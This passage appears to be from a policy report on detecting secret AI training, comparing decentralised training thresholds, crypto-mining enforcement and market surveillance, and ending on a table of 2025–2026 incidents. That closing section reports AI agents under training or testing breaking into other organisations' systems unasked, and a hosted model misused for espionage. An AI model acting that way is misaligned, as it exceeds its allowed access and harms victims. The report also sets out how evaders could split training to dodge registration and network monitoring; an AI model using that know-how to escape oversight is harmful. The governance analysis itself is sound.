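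An inspector who found one site might learn about others from its records or staff. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities at short notice 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since the rest of a network could keep training after losing one site.

### The number of people involved

Someone has to buy, install and repair the equipment at every site, and any of these people might report the training run. If they decide independently, the risk of exposure grows with their number. If there is one such person per site and each has a 1% chance of reporting the run, the 34-site run has a 29% chance of exposure and the 625-site run a 99.8% chance. If the chance per person is only 0.1%, these figures fall to 3% and 46%, and the 4,706-site run has a 99% chance.

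The calculation is rough because a technician could look after several sites without knowing what they were for. The people involved also aren't independent, since a government can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Rahman likewise rates their effectiveness as high against private groups and low against states.

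MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues more confidently that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and that no one could guarantee every technician's silence. But Rahman's own table lists fewer than 5,000 sites even for 10^26 FLOP, and only 34 for 10^25. American whistleblowers may soon be paid for reporting violations of chip export rules under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, although the act would not cover unauthorised training as such.

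### A treaty limit of 16 H100s

MIRI's proposed treaty shows how hard it is to write a rule for training spread over many small sites. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require the owner of any "covered chip cluster" to register it and accept monitoring. In the original version, a cluster was covered if it had more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips counted as one cluster if they were in the same place, had a connection faster than 25 Gbit/s, or were "networked to perform workloads together".

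The last condition already made a secret decentralised run illegal, but inspectors would have struggled to enforce it. If they found one small site, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger. The 25 Gbit/s condition wouldn't have helped, because decentralised training works at less than a hundredth of that speed.

The definition also measured only speed, but a site needs enough memory to hold the model and the data that training produces. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site full of them can hold a much larger model and stay below the limit. In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a second limit of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, as much as 16 H100s have. Rahman estimates that this reduces the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and that a developer would need about five times as many sites for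 a model of the same quality. MIRI said the change would nearly double the cost of evasion, while in a later paper Rahman estimates an increase of about 50% for a 10^25 run. The additional sites may matter more than the added cost, because each one needs people and premises.

### Splitting work among cloud providers

A developer could also rent the chips and divide the work so that no single account reaches a reporting limit. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the similar offence in banking. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that cloud providers could detect work divided over time or among accounts and providers, as well as training disguised as something else. According to the paper, providers already collect most of the information they would need, such as how many chips a customer reserves, for how long, and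 how much data goes in and out.

For this to work, the providers would have to identify their customers and report large jobs to a central body, which could match the records using code numbers instead of names. No such body exists, and governments in different countries would have to agree on one. Seferis and Fist don't expect to stop every evader, but they would count it as a success if evasion made a training run take three years or more, because the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

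They also assume that fewer than ten providers can handle frontier training. That is reasonable if each part of the run needs thousands of chips, but a developer setting up a 16-chip site could rent from a much smaller company or buy the chips. A central body that received reports only from the largest providers, and only about large jobs, would miss such a site.

### Does dispersal defeat compute thresholds?

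Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI developers as firms, raised the problem in 2024, soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argued that a customer check with a published threshold gives evaders "precise instructions" for avoiding it, because they can divide a training run into parts that each fall below the threshold. He feared that strict rules would push AI development out of sight, as drug laws have done with drugs.

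Ball said that this might never work. He didn't know whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip. Owners who don't know each other have since trained one model together, Covenant-72B, and later research indicates that a run can use different kinds of chip. The political scientist Milton Mueller goes further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises his view as being that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governments would have to control all distributed computing to govern AI this way. The paper itself warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

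The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears were overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites, and governments can track their chip purchases. Transformer also quoted Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who thought frontier training on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow. In a later review, Epoch AI was more optimistic about the technology and identified the supply of chips as the main obstacle, which contradicts Erdil's argument but not Heim and Pilz's.

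In an October 2026 article in Mint, three academics at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar case for a global pause. They accept that training a small model on a single computer may be undetectable. But they argue that to go well beyond current frontier models, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that it was using them for something else.

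The two sides are partly discussing different training runs. Rahman's cheaper scenarios produce models like those of 2023 and 2024, while the Berkeley academics are worried about models more powerful than any that exist. How easily a dangerous model could be trained in secret depends largely on how much computation it takes. If it takes far more than 10^26 FLOP, the chips and staff will be hard to hide, but if efficiency gains bring a dangerous ability down to a few times 10^23 FLOP, a project the size of Covenant-72B would be enough to produce it.

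It would also help to know how much model quality falls when training is spread over hundreds of sites. A large developer could measure this openly by dividing the chips in one data centre into several hundred groups and limiting the traffic between them. A census of existing chips would show how many a register was likely to miss.

Reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for solving problems, could make evasion easier. Most of the work is generating attempted solutions, which separate sites can do with little communication between them. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for its INTELLECT-2 model, and the ones generating solutions did four times as much computation as those updating the model. If developers shift more of their computation to this stage, spreading training over many sites will be less of a disadvantage.

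### What small owners would have to bear

Rahman expects the memory limit to be a light burden, because research workstations with four to eight chips and standard servers with eight H100s fall below it. Each INTELLECT-1 site had about eight H100s, so no single site would have needed to register. But one server with eight B200s, the minimum for joining Covenant-72B, has about 14% more processing performance than the treaty allows without registration. Four of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips would also exceed that limit in 16-bit arithmetic. Unless governments raised the limit, a rule meant for clusters would soon cover single machines in university departments and small companies. Raising it would let evaders run more powerful sites without registering.

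Those owners would have to register their machines, report sales and transfers, and let inspectors in at short notice. Ball notes that most universities have at best a few hundred AI chips and could do much more if they pooled them. Under the treaty, a group of universities that pooled their chips would count as one cluster, even if each had only a few. Kryś and colleagues note that decentralised training could also keep private data where it is and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. A regulator looking for a hidden network would find many lawful ones with the same hardware and similar traffic. Nobody has yet measured how often it would mistake one for the other.

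## How utilities and police find illegal cryptocurrency mining

Governments already have experience searching for computation at small, scattered sites. For years, utilities and police in Malaysia, Iran and several other countries have looked for cryptocurrency mining machines in houses, shops and factories. They have found thousands of sites, often because the operators stole electricity or used a subsidised supply.

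### Why miners run their machines day and night

Bitcoin pays a reward to whoever adds the next block of transactions to its public ledger. To win it, a mining machine combines the block's data with a trial number and computes a hash of the result. If the hash isn't below a target value, the machine tries another number. Figures in Shakoor's *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection* (2024) imply that a recent model makes about 100 trillion attempts a second and draws about 3 kW. Because income depends on the number of attempts and machines lose value as faster models come out, owners run them around the clock. Their electricity use hardly changes between day and night, unlike a household's. Most miners share their work and rewards through a mining pool, so their machines stay in contact with the pool's server.

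### Stolen power in Malaysia

Some Malaysian miners tamper with the electricity meter so that it records less than they use. Others run a cable from the supply line straight to their machines, bypassing the meter. If the rest of the house stays connected to the meter, the bill can look normal.

Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), watches for spikes in demand and checks meters for tampering. Eng's *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* says it also keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants. Free Malaysia Today's *5,133 kes curi elektrik sejak 2021, kerugian cecah RM41 juta* (2026) reports that by 2025 TNB had installed 5.56 million smart meters, which transmit electricity readings remotely. Officials also use drones and handheld thermal devices. Like thermal images of data centres, these tools show heat but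 not what produces it, and Shakoor notes that good ventilation often makes them ineffective.

Electricity theft "mostly linked" to cryptocurrency mining cost TNB RM5.14 billion, or more than $1 billion, between 2020 and 2025, according to The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025). TNB found such theft at 14,489 premises, but this led to only 77 investigation papers, about one for every 190 premises.

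### Comparing a transformer with its customers' bills

A miner who bypasses the meter still takes power from the local transformer, which supplies a group of streets or buildings. TNB has been piloting meters on these transformers, so that it can compare what each one supplies with what its customers pay for:

unexplained use = energy supplied − energy billed − expected losses in the wires

In an invented example, a transformer supplies 100,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to 200 homes in a 30-day month. The utility bills the homes for a total of 80,000 kWh and expects to lose 5,000 kWh as heat in the wires. That leaves 15,000 kWh unexplained, which over 720 hours is equivalent to a constant load of about 21 kW, enough for seven mining machines.

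The comparison narrows the search to 200 homes but doesn't identify the thief, and a faulty meter could also cause the gap. Hourly readings help because a gap that stays at 21 kW all night looks more like mining than like air conditioning run on stolen power. Inspectors can then check the meters and wiring of the most suspicious homes.

Small thefts can go unnoticed because the utility's estimate of losses is uncertain, much as nuclear accounting can miss a small amount of plutonium. A utility whose estimate could be wrong by 2,000 kWh a month would struggle to notice a single mining machine, which uses about 2,200 kWh. Shakoor adds that the method requires every customer to have a smart meter and all the meters' clocks to agree. The method also can't detect a miner who pays for the power, because the amount supplied and the amount billed rise together.

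In February 2026 a member of parliament asked how many cases Malaysia's transformer and smart meters had detected, and the minister reported 5,133 electricity thefts since 2021, with losses of RM41 million, according to Free Malaysia Today. That is about RM8,000 per case, compared with RM355,000 per premises in TNB's larger total. The losses may be smaller because the meters caught thieves early, or because most of these thefts had nothing to do with mining.

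### How small and how soon

In July 2026 police in the state of Johor raided three houses and a shop with living quarters above it. Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) reports that the operation had been running for about a month before police and TNB traced it. The four buildings held 71 machines, an average of about 18 per building, which would draw roughly 53 kW in each. TNB estimated its losses at RM67,502.

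Other thefts probably last much longer. The Johor operation cost TNB about RM17,000 per building per month. Two houses that officials inspected in May cost it about the same, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). At that rate, losses would take about 21 months to reach the average of RM355,000. This is only a rough guide to how long thefts go unnoticed, because some premises may have been larger.

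Between 2022 and May 2026, Malaysian police seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids and arrested 629 people, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). They seized an average of about 25 machines per raid, which would together draw around 75 kW. These totals don't show how many searches found nothing, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from them.

Correct detections can also harm innocent people. TNB may hold a landlord responsible for electricity that a tenant stole. Yahya (2026), in *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB*, reports that owners of rented houses face claims of hundreds of thousands of ringgit. In May the deputy energy minister advised landlords to put the electricity account in the tenant's name, which would protect the landlord and give the utility a better record of who was using the power.

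### Kuwait's before-and-after test

Kuwait's campaign in April 2025 concentrated on Al-Wafrah, in the far south of the country. Officials said miners were using about 100 homes there, some of which consumed up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity, according to The Star's *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025). After the raids, the area's electricity consumption fell by 55%, though Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) reports a 60% fall.

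If mining accounted for the whole drop, it had been using more electricity than everything else in the area combined. The drop is stronger evidence than a count of confiscated machines because it shows how much the raids changed. But the figures come from the government that ran the campaign, and they cover such a short period that the weather could have affected them. Miners may also have switched off their machines until the police left, or moved them elsewhere.

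The effect of a crackdown was unusually easy to measure in Al-Wafrah, because the same number of machines in a large industrial city would have made little difference to total electricity demand. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that all of Kuwait did only 0.05% of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2022.

### Iran's informants

Iran licenses some miners, but many others use cheap electricity without permission. In 2021 the state grid company, Tavanir, doubled its maximum reward for tip-offs to 200 million rials, or $873. TechCentral reports that this was 7.5 times the monthly minimum wage and describes the public as a key source of intelligence. CoinGeek's *Iran using intelligence officers to hunt block reward miners* reports that the intelligence ministry also set up committees around the country to find unlicensed miners.

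According to Forkast, Tavanir said later that year that it had identified 5,380 illegal sites and seized 216,758 machines, or about 40 per site. It didn't say how many of the sites it found through tips. It later offered about $23 for each machine reported, according to Protos' *Iran is offering $20 bounty to snitch on illegal crypto miners*. An informant who reported a site with 40 machines would get about $920, close to the old maximum. Someone who knew of one machine in a neighbour's garage would have much less reason to call, since the reward would be only about $23.

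The campaign did not end illegal mining. According to CoinGeek's *Illegal crypto mining threatens Iran power grid*, the head of Tehran province's electricity distributor estimated that Iran had more than 427,000 mining machines, 95% of them illegal, drawing over 1,400 MW in total. The machine count and power draw are consistent, at about 3.3 kW per machine, but he may have calculated one from the other. The National reported in June 2026 that a deputy energy minister was still frustrated by the problem.

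Some operators avoid attention by using a connection where high consumption is normal. Shakoor describes factory owners who shut down their less profitable production lines and mine instead, or who mine on holidays. The factory's electricity use barely changes, so a utility comparing it with last year's would see nothing unusual.

### Mining returns to China

China was the world's largest mining country until it banned mining in 2021. Published estimates of its share of global mining then fell to zero, but by the end of October 2025 its share had recovered to 14%, behind only the United States and Russia. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes these figures to Hashrate Index, which tracks the industry.

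Bitcoin News reports that mining machines worldwide were making more than 1,100 × 10^18 attempts a second. If each machine made 100 trillion attempts a second, China's share would require about 1.5 million machines drawing 4.6 gigawatts, despite the ban on mining there. More efficient machines would reduce both figures, but the load would probably still exceed that of any AI data centre in Epoch AI's database.

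The fall to zero may overstate the real decline. Miners can connect through foreign servers to hide their location, and Bitcoin News says that many moved their machines to remote areas instead of leaving the country. Sales records support the claim that mining later recovered. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*.

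Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) reports that some of the new mining takes place in Xinjiang, where power is cheap, and that miners also use surplus data centre capacity. There is little public evidence of what the Chinese state's own network and electricity monitoring has found, so it is unclear whether officials failed to find these miners or found them and let them continue.

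### Finding miners in network traffic

*MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researchers at Zhejiang University in China used to monitor their campus's internet connection for ten months in 2023. A mining pool's server repeatedly sends jobs to a mining machine, which sends back results. The sizes and timing of these messages form a distinctive pattern, even when encryption hides their contents.

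MineShark first uses a classifier to flag connections with this pattern. It then discards addresses that mostly receive harmless traffic. Finally, it contacts the remaining servers and checks whether they respond like mining pools. This last step provides an independent second test, because a server with similar traffic that isn't a pool is unlikely to respond like one.

Xi and colleagues compared the classifier with two earlier ones, first on prepared test data and then on traffic from the campus, nearly all of it innocent:

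| Classifier | Mining detected in tests | False-alarm rate in tests | Share of campus traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineShark | 98.9% | 0.1% | under 3% |
| Crypto-Aegis | 96.7% | 2.5% | over 30% |
| IoT-Light | 94.8% | 6.8% | over 30% |

All three did much worse on campus traffic than their test results suggested. One version of MineShark had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in tests but flagged 2.2% of real traffic. The later checks removed more than 99.3% of the false alarms and left around 100 suspicious addresses a day. Over the ten months, the system confirmed 105 mining pools, about one every three days.

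Commercial security systems on the same network took an average of five days longer than MineShark to detect unencrypted mining and 19 days longer to detect encrypted mining. They missed 13 of the 105 pools. But the comparison favours MineShark, because when a commercial system found a pool first, it blocked the connection, so MineShark had nothing to detect. The amount of mining that went undetected by every system is unknown.

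### Finding miners in meter data

Published results from electricity meters are less impressive. *Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri, 2025) used readings taken every 15 minutes from 58 customers in Iran, 41 of them miners. Its best method classified 85% of the customers correctly when trained on labelled examples and 74% without them. Classifying every customer as a miner would have been correct for 71% of them.

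The mix of customers also makes the results hard to apply to a real electricity network, where miners are rare. Suppose a utility has 100,000 customers, 100 of them miners, and a classifier correctly classifies 85% of each group. It would find 85 miners and wrongly flag nearly 15,000 other customers.

Other equipment produces similar readings, which makes miners harder to identify. Shakoor gives water pumps and electric heaters as examples. *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining* (Amiri and Askari, 2022) reports that Iranian utilities have found many normal customers who look very much like miners. Shakoor also points out that none of these methods works on a miner who bypasses the meter. Meter analysis is therefore most useful against miners who pay a subsidised price, and transformer comparisons against those who don't pay at all.

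### What carries over to AI chips

In campaigns against illegal mining, utilities and police have found computing sites far smaller than those satellite analysts can see. The average Malaysian raid found machines that drew about as much power as 50 H100s. A decentralised training site with 16 H100s would draw 22 kW, about as much as the mining in the transformer example.

However, an AI developer has much less reason to steal electricity. Johor police estimated that the mining operation made RM80,000 to RM100,000 a month in profit. Paying for the electricity would have cut that profit by at least two-thirds. At an assumed price of $0.10 per kWh, electricity for an H100 and its share of the site's other equipment costs about $0.14 an hour, or 7% of a $2 hourly rental price. Paying the full bill would add little to the developer's costs, and the transformer comparison would then not detect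 the developer.

The size of the bill could still attract attention if the site were in a home. A 22 kW load would use about 40 times as much electricity as one of the homes in the example, twice the ratio that Kuwait reported for its heaviest users. In an office or small factory, it could look like ordinary business use. A utility looking for such sites would have to investigate paying customers, and would encounter many more innocent ones.

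An inspector would also have more trouble telling what AI chips found inside were being used for, because they have many possible uses. Modern Bitcoin machines can only mine, so finding one running establishes its purpose.

Network monitoring can only partly be applied to AI training. Miners use a common protocol and stay in contact with pools that anyone can join. Anyone can also join open training networks such as the one behind Covenant-72B, but a secret network could use its own protocol and exchange updates only occasionally. It could also reject connections from unknown computers, in which case MineShark's final check would not work.

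Bitcoin also provides a public measure of how much mining is taking place. The network regularly adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle so that miners find a block about every ten minutes. Anyone can therefore estimate the total:

attempts per second ≈ difficulty × 2^32 ÷ 600 seconds

The total amount of mining doesn't show where the machines are, so estimates for individual countries are much less certain. But investigators can compare it with the mining they already know about. AI training, unlike mining, adds nothing to a public ledger, and a developer can keep the finished model secret. The closest substitute is a count of the chips manufacturers have sold, which shows how much computing is possible but not how much anyone is doing.

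## How market regulators watch trading software

A trading program can send thousands of orders from one rented server, using far less electricity than a small Bitcoin mine. Regulators can still reconstruct what it did, often to within a fraction of a second, because a trader can reach an exchange only through a supervised firm that must record every order.

### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

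The largest of these records is the US Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders for American shares and share options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed it after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to Better Markets (2026), a campaign group, nearly $1 trillion of stock market value temporarily disappeared that day, and some shares fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000.

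Until then, the SEC had often relied on "blue sheets", named after the colour of the original paper forms, to get details of trades from brokers. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that these cover only completed trades, so they don't show orders that traders place and then cancel. For the audit trail, exchanges and brokers must report each time they receive, create, pass on, change, cancel or execute an order. The SEC approved the plan in 2016, but the exchanges did not declare the system fully in place until July 2024.

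The reports follow a fixed timetable:

| Deadline (US Eastern time) | Step |
|---|---|
| Day after the trade, 8 a.m. | Exchanges and brokers send in their records |
| Same day, noon | The operator tells them about errors |
| Second day, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data |
| Third day, 8 a.m. | Firms send in corrections |
| Sixth day, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see corrected and linked data |

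This is too slow to stop a crash that lasts a few minutes, but it lets investigators reconstruct one afterwards.

The system follows an order by joining the firms' reports into a chain. Suppose an investor places an order with one broker, which passes it to a second broker, which sends it to an exchange. Each firm gives the order its own number. The central database matches these numbers and assigns one identifier to the whole chain. Since the sender and the receiver both report, the exchange's report would have no match if the second broker left out the order. Inspectors who search for undeclared data centres have no second report to compare in this way.

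Investigators also need to compare orders from different firms, which requires accurate clocks. Brokers must keep theirs within 50 milliseconds of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's time, and exchanges within 100 microseconds. Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds without breaking the rule. If their records show two orders 60 milliseconds apart, the times alone don't establish which came first. If both orders went to the same exchange, its records can show the sequence.

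To link orders to a customer, the broker converts the customer's Social Security or taxpayer number into another value and sends that value to an isolated part of the system, which converts it again into a customer code. An American customer should get the same code at every broker, so regulators can follow that person's trading across accounts without storing the original number. The SEC acknowledges that this is less reliable for foreigners, who may show different identity documents to different brokers and get several codes.

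In 2024 the database took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. The 2016 plan had expected 58 billion a day. The SEC had estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, or roughly $1 per million events at the 2024 volume. That excludes what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their reports.

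### How Navinder Sarao moved the market

Navinder Sarao was a trader in Hounslow, west London, and the only employee of his own company. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), he traded E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these contracts.

Traders in this market can see how many contracts others are offering to buy or sell at the ten nearest prices on each side. If the offers to sell greatly outnumber the offers to buy, many people and programs treat this as a sign that the price will fall and trade accordingly. In 2009 Sarao had a commercial trading program altered to exploit this reaction. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), the program placed four to six very large sell orders slightly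 above the lowest price on offer. It moved the orders whenever the market moved, so other traders could see them but were very unlikely to buy at those prices.

While these orders pushed the price down, Sarao sold other contracts and bought them back more cheaply. He then cancelled the large orders and bought contracts to resell as the price recovered. Each point on the index is worth $50 per contract, so a trader who sold 1,000 contracts and bought them back one point lower would make $50,000.

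Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them is called spoofing, and stacking them at several prices is called layering. The CFTC compared Sarao's layering orders with other traders' orders on 12 days:

| | Sarao's layering orders | Other traders' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled without any trade | over 99% | under 49% (orders of similar size) |
| Average size | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
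| Average changes per order | 161 | under 1 |

On 6 May 2010, the program ran continuously from 11:17 a.m. to 1:40 p.m. Chicago time. Its orders were worth up to about $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. Sarao also entered 135 smaller orders by hand and cancelled 132 of them before anyone could trade against them.

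Sarao switched the program off at 1:40 p.m. A minute later the futures price began to fall, losing 3% in three minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. The fall spread to shares. He made about $879,000 that day, according to the criminal complaint, excerpted on the legal blog BrokeAndBroker.

Navinder Singh Sarao probably didn't cause the flash crash alone. The first explanation was one very large sale by an American trader. City A.M.'s *Three surprising takes from the “flash crash” trader Navinder Singh Sarao* reports that regulators later used Sarao's orders to explain why that sale did so much damage. A Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News noted that he might only have profited from existing price swings.

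### What the exchange and regulators had noticed

The exchange had been suspicious of Sarao for more than a year. Between September 2008 and October 2009, it saw him place and cancel orders before the market opened, which apparently affected the expected opening price significantly. It contacted him in March 2009, according to Business Insider's *The trader allegedly connected to the 2010 'Flash Crash' supposedly bragged about*, and again in a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash. Sarao later said to his broker that he had told the exchange to "kiss my ass".

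In March 2010 he told CME officials that he was just showing a friend what high-frequency traders did almost 24 hours a day, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015). The letter of 6 May concerned orders placed before the opening, so it doesn't show that the exchange had recognised the layering program, which ran during normal trading.

From the first day, the exchange held the records that would later expose Sarao. In their report on the crash, published on 30 September 2010, the CFTC and the SEC named the imbalance between buy and sell orders as one of the causes, but they did not identify Sarao as the source of a large share of the sell orders.

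The affidavit behind the criminal charges attributes that analysis to an expert and an unnamed consulting group that had studied the order records. The law firm Hagens Berman said in 2015 that its client, an anonymous trader, had provided the original lead by finding the pattern in market data and taking it to the CFTC. The firm had an interest in saying so, because the CFTC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties. If the firm is right, an outsider recognised the pattern before the officials who could demand the full records.

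Layering was already known at the time. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, fined the trading firm Trillium for similar conduct in 2010. But other traders also cancelled many of their large orders, so a cancelled order is not suspicious in itself. Sarao's figures stand out only after someone groups the orders by trader and calculates how often each trader cancels.

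Investigators then had to establish what he intended. The most useful evidence was his emails asking for a "cancel if close" function that would withdraw an order if the market came near it. The CFTC's spoofing charge covers only the period from July 2011, when Congress's explicit ban took effect, so for the day of the crash the agency had to rely on older rules against manipulation.

Prosecutors filed charges in February 2015, four years and nine months after the crash, and police in England arrested Sarao that April. By then he had used the layering program on at least 442 days. The CFTC alleged he was still spoofing in the month of his arrest. He had made about $40 million trading E-minis, though not necessarily all of it from spoofing. He was extradited in November 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, and pleaded guilty. In a settlement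 with the CFTC (2016), he also admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash.

The Consolidated Audit Trail would not have caught him, because it covers shares and options but not futures. Investigators could have gathered the evidence faster with a similar database for futures, but someone would still have had to search the data for the right pattern.

### How the EU identifies trading programs

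Since January 2018, MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has required investment firms to declare algorithmic trading. It defines this as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. A firm must notify the regulator in its own country and the regulator of each trading venue it uses. Regulators can then ask for a description of its strategies, trading limits and safety controls. The notifications show regulators which firms to question, but don't list every program those firms run.

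A separate rule requires the trading venue's records to identify, for each order, the program or person within the firm that made the investment decision and the one that decided how to carry it out. If this rule had applied in Chicago, investigators who suspected Sarao could have searched for his layering program's identifying code and found its orders on all 442 days. The orders he entered by hand would have carried his own code instead.

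These codes don't show whether a program's trading is deceptive. Firms also assign the codes themselves, so a firm could give two programs the same code or mark an automated order as a human decision. A regulator would need the firm's software records to check.

| | US Consolidated Audit Trail | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| What links the orders | A code for each customer | Codes for the client and for the program or person responsible |
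| Who holds the order records | One central database | Each trading venue, for five years |
| When regulators get them | Raw data after two days, linked data after six | On request; completed trades by the end of the next working day |
| Clock accuracy | 50 milliseconds for brokers | 100 microseconds for high-frequency traders |

An investigator looking into a trader who was active in Paris, Frankfurt and Amsterdam may have to collect order records from each venue and combine them. The American system does this in advance for every order, but it costs more and puts much sensitive information in one place.

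### Objections to a single database

**Security and privacy.** A thief who broke into the original database could have learned who American investors were and what they traded. The American Securities Association, a trade group, argued that collecting their personal details also violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

The SEC has since removed these details in stages. In 2020 it dropped Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) dropped Americans' names, addresses and years of birth, on the grounds that criminals could use them to impersonate a customer. In January 2026 the SEC extended the exemption to foreigners and companies and allowed the exchanges to delete the details they had already collected.

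Regulators can still follow one customer's trades by code, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name. Brokers usually have 10 business days to answer this request, known as a blue-sheet request. The trades remain in the database, and a thief could use them to study an investment firm's strategy.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of trading activity, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents have challenged this in court too. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's power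 to require the database, but the court had put that case on hold until at least July 2026.

The SEC has also saved money by letting the exchanges keep less data. They may now delete market makers' option quotes after six months and everything else after three years. Under a three-year limit, records from the day of the flash crash could have disappeared in May 2013, almost two years before prosecutors charged Sarao, unless investigators had already copied them.

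Few of those involved want to close the system. The exchanges told the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*), and FINRA (2026) also defended the need for a consolidated record. On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the database and pay its own costs from money approved by Congress. Firms would report much the same information as now. The proposal would also limit use of the data to authorised regulatory staff, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, so the current arrangements still apply.

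### Which AI activities pass through a gateway

Market surveillance depends on a compulsory gateway, a point that an activity must pass through and where someone has a duty to record it. Sarao could work alone in London, but he needed a broker to reach the exchange in Chicago, and he used four. He also had to place his orders on the exchange, because spoofing works only if other traders see them. An AI developer doesn't need anyone else to see a training run, since it produces the same model whether or not others know about it.

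Some AI activities do pass through a company that could keep records, but the user can often go around it:

| Activity | Who could record it | Way around |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model on its developer's servers | The developer, which can log every request | Download a model and run it privately |
| Training on rented chips | The cloud provider, through customer checks and billing | Buy chips or split the work among providers |
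| Training on one's own chips | The chip seller, but only at the time of sale | Buy second-hand or smuggled chips |
| Running a downloaded model | Nobody, if the user owns the computer | None needed |
| An AI agent trading shares | The broker and the exchange | None on a supervised exchange |
| An AI agent visiting websites | Each website and internet provider, for its own part | Use several accounts and connections |

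Share trading by AI agents is the easiest of these to supervise, because existing rules apply to an order whether a person or a program created it. For the other activities, a government would have to create a gateway by law. For example, it could require developers to do all large training runs in licensed data centres that report how much computing each customer uses. Regulators would have good records of the licensed sites, but they would still have to search for developers who trained models elsewhere.

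## AI agents and misuse of hosted models

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools and networks. There are no compulsory records of their activity on the internet like those kept for trading on a stock exchange. An agent's developer may have a log of what the agent tried to do, and each website may have a log of the requests it received, but nobody is required to compare them.

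In 2025 and 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems. Some were working for people who misused a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and is available to customers through an account. Developers were training or testing the others and had not asked them to break into anything.

### Who noticed, and how late

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to victims or authorities | Public disclosure |
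|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Anthropic's Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025, by Anthropic | During the next ten days | 13 November 2025 |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August, by OpenAI | 10 September | Late September 2026 |
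| Tests of Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July 2026 |

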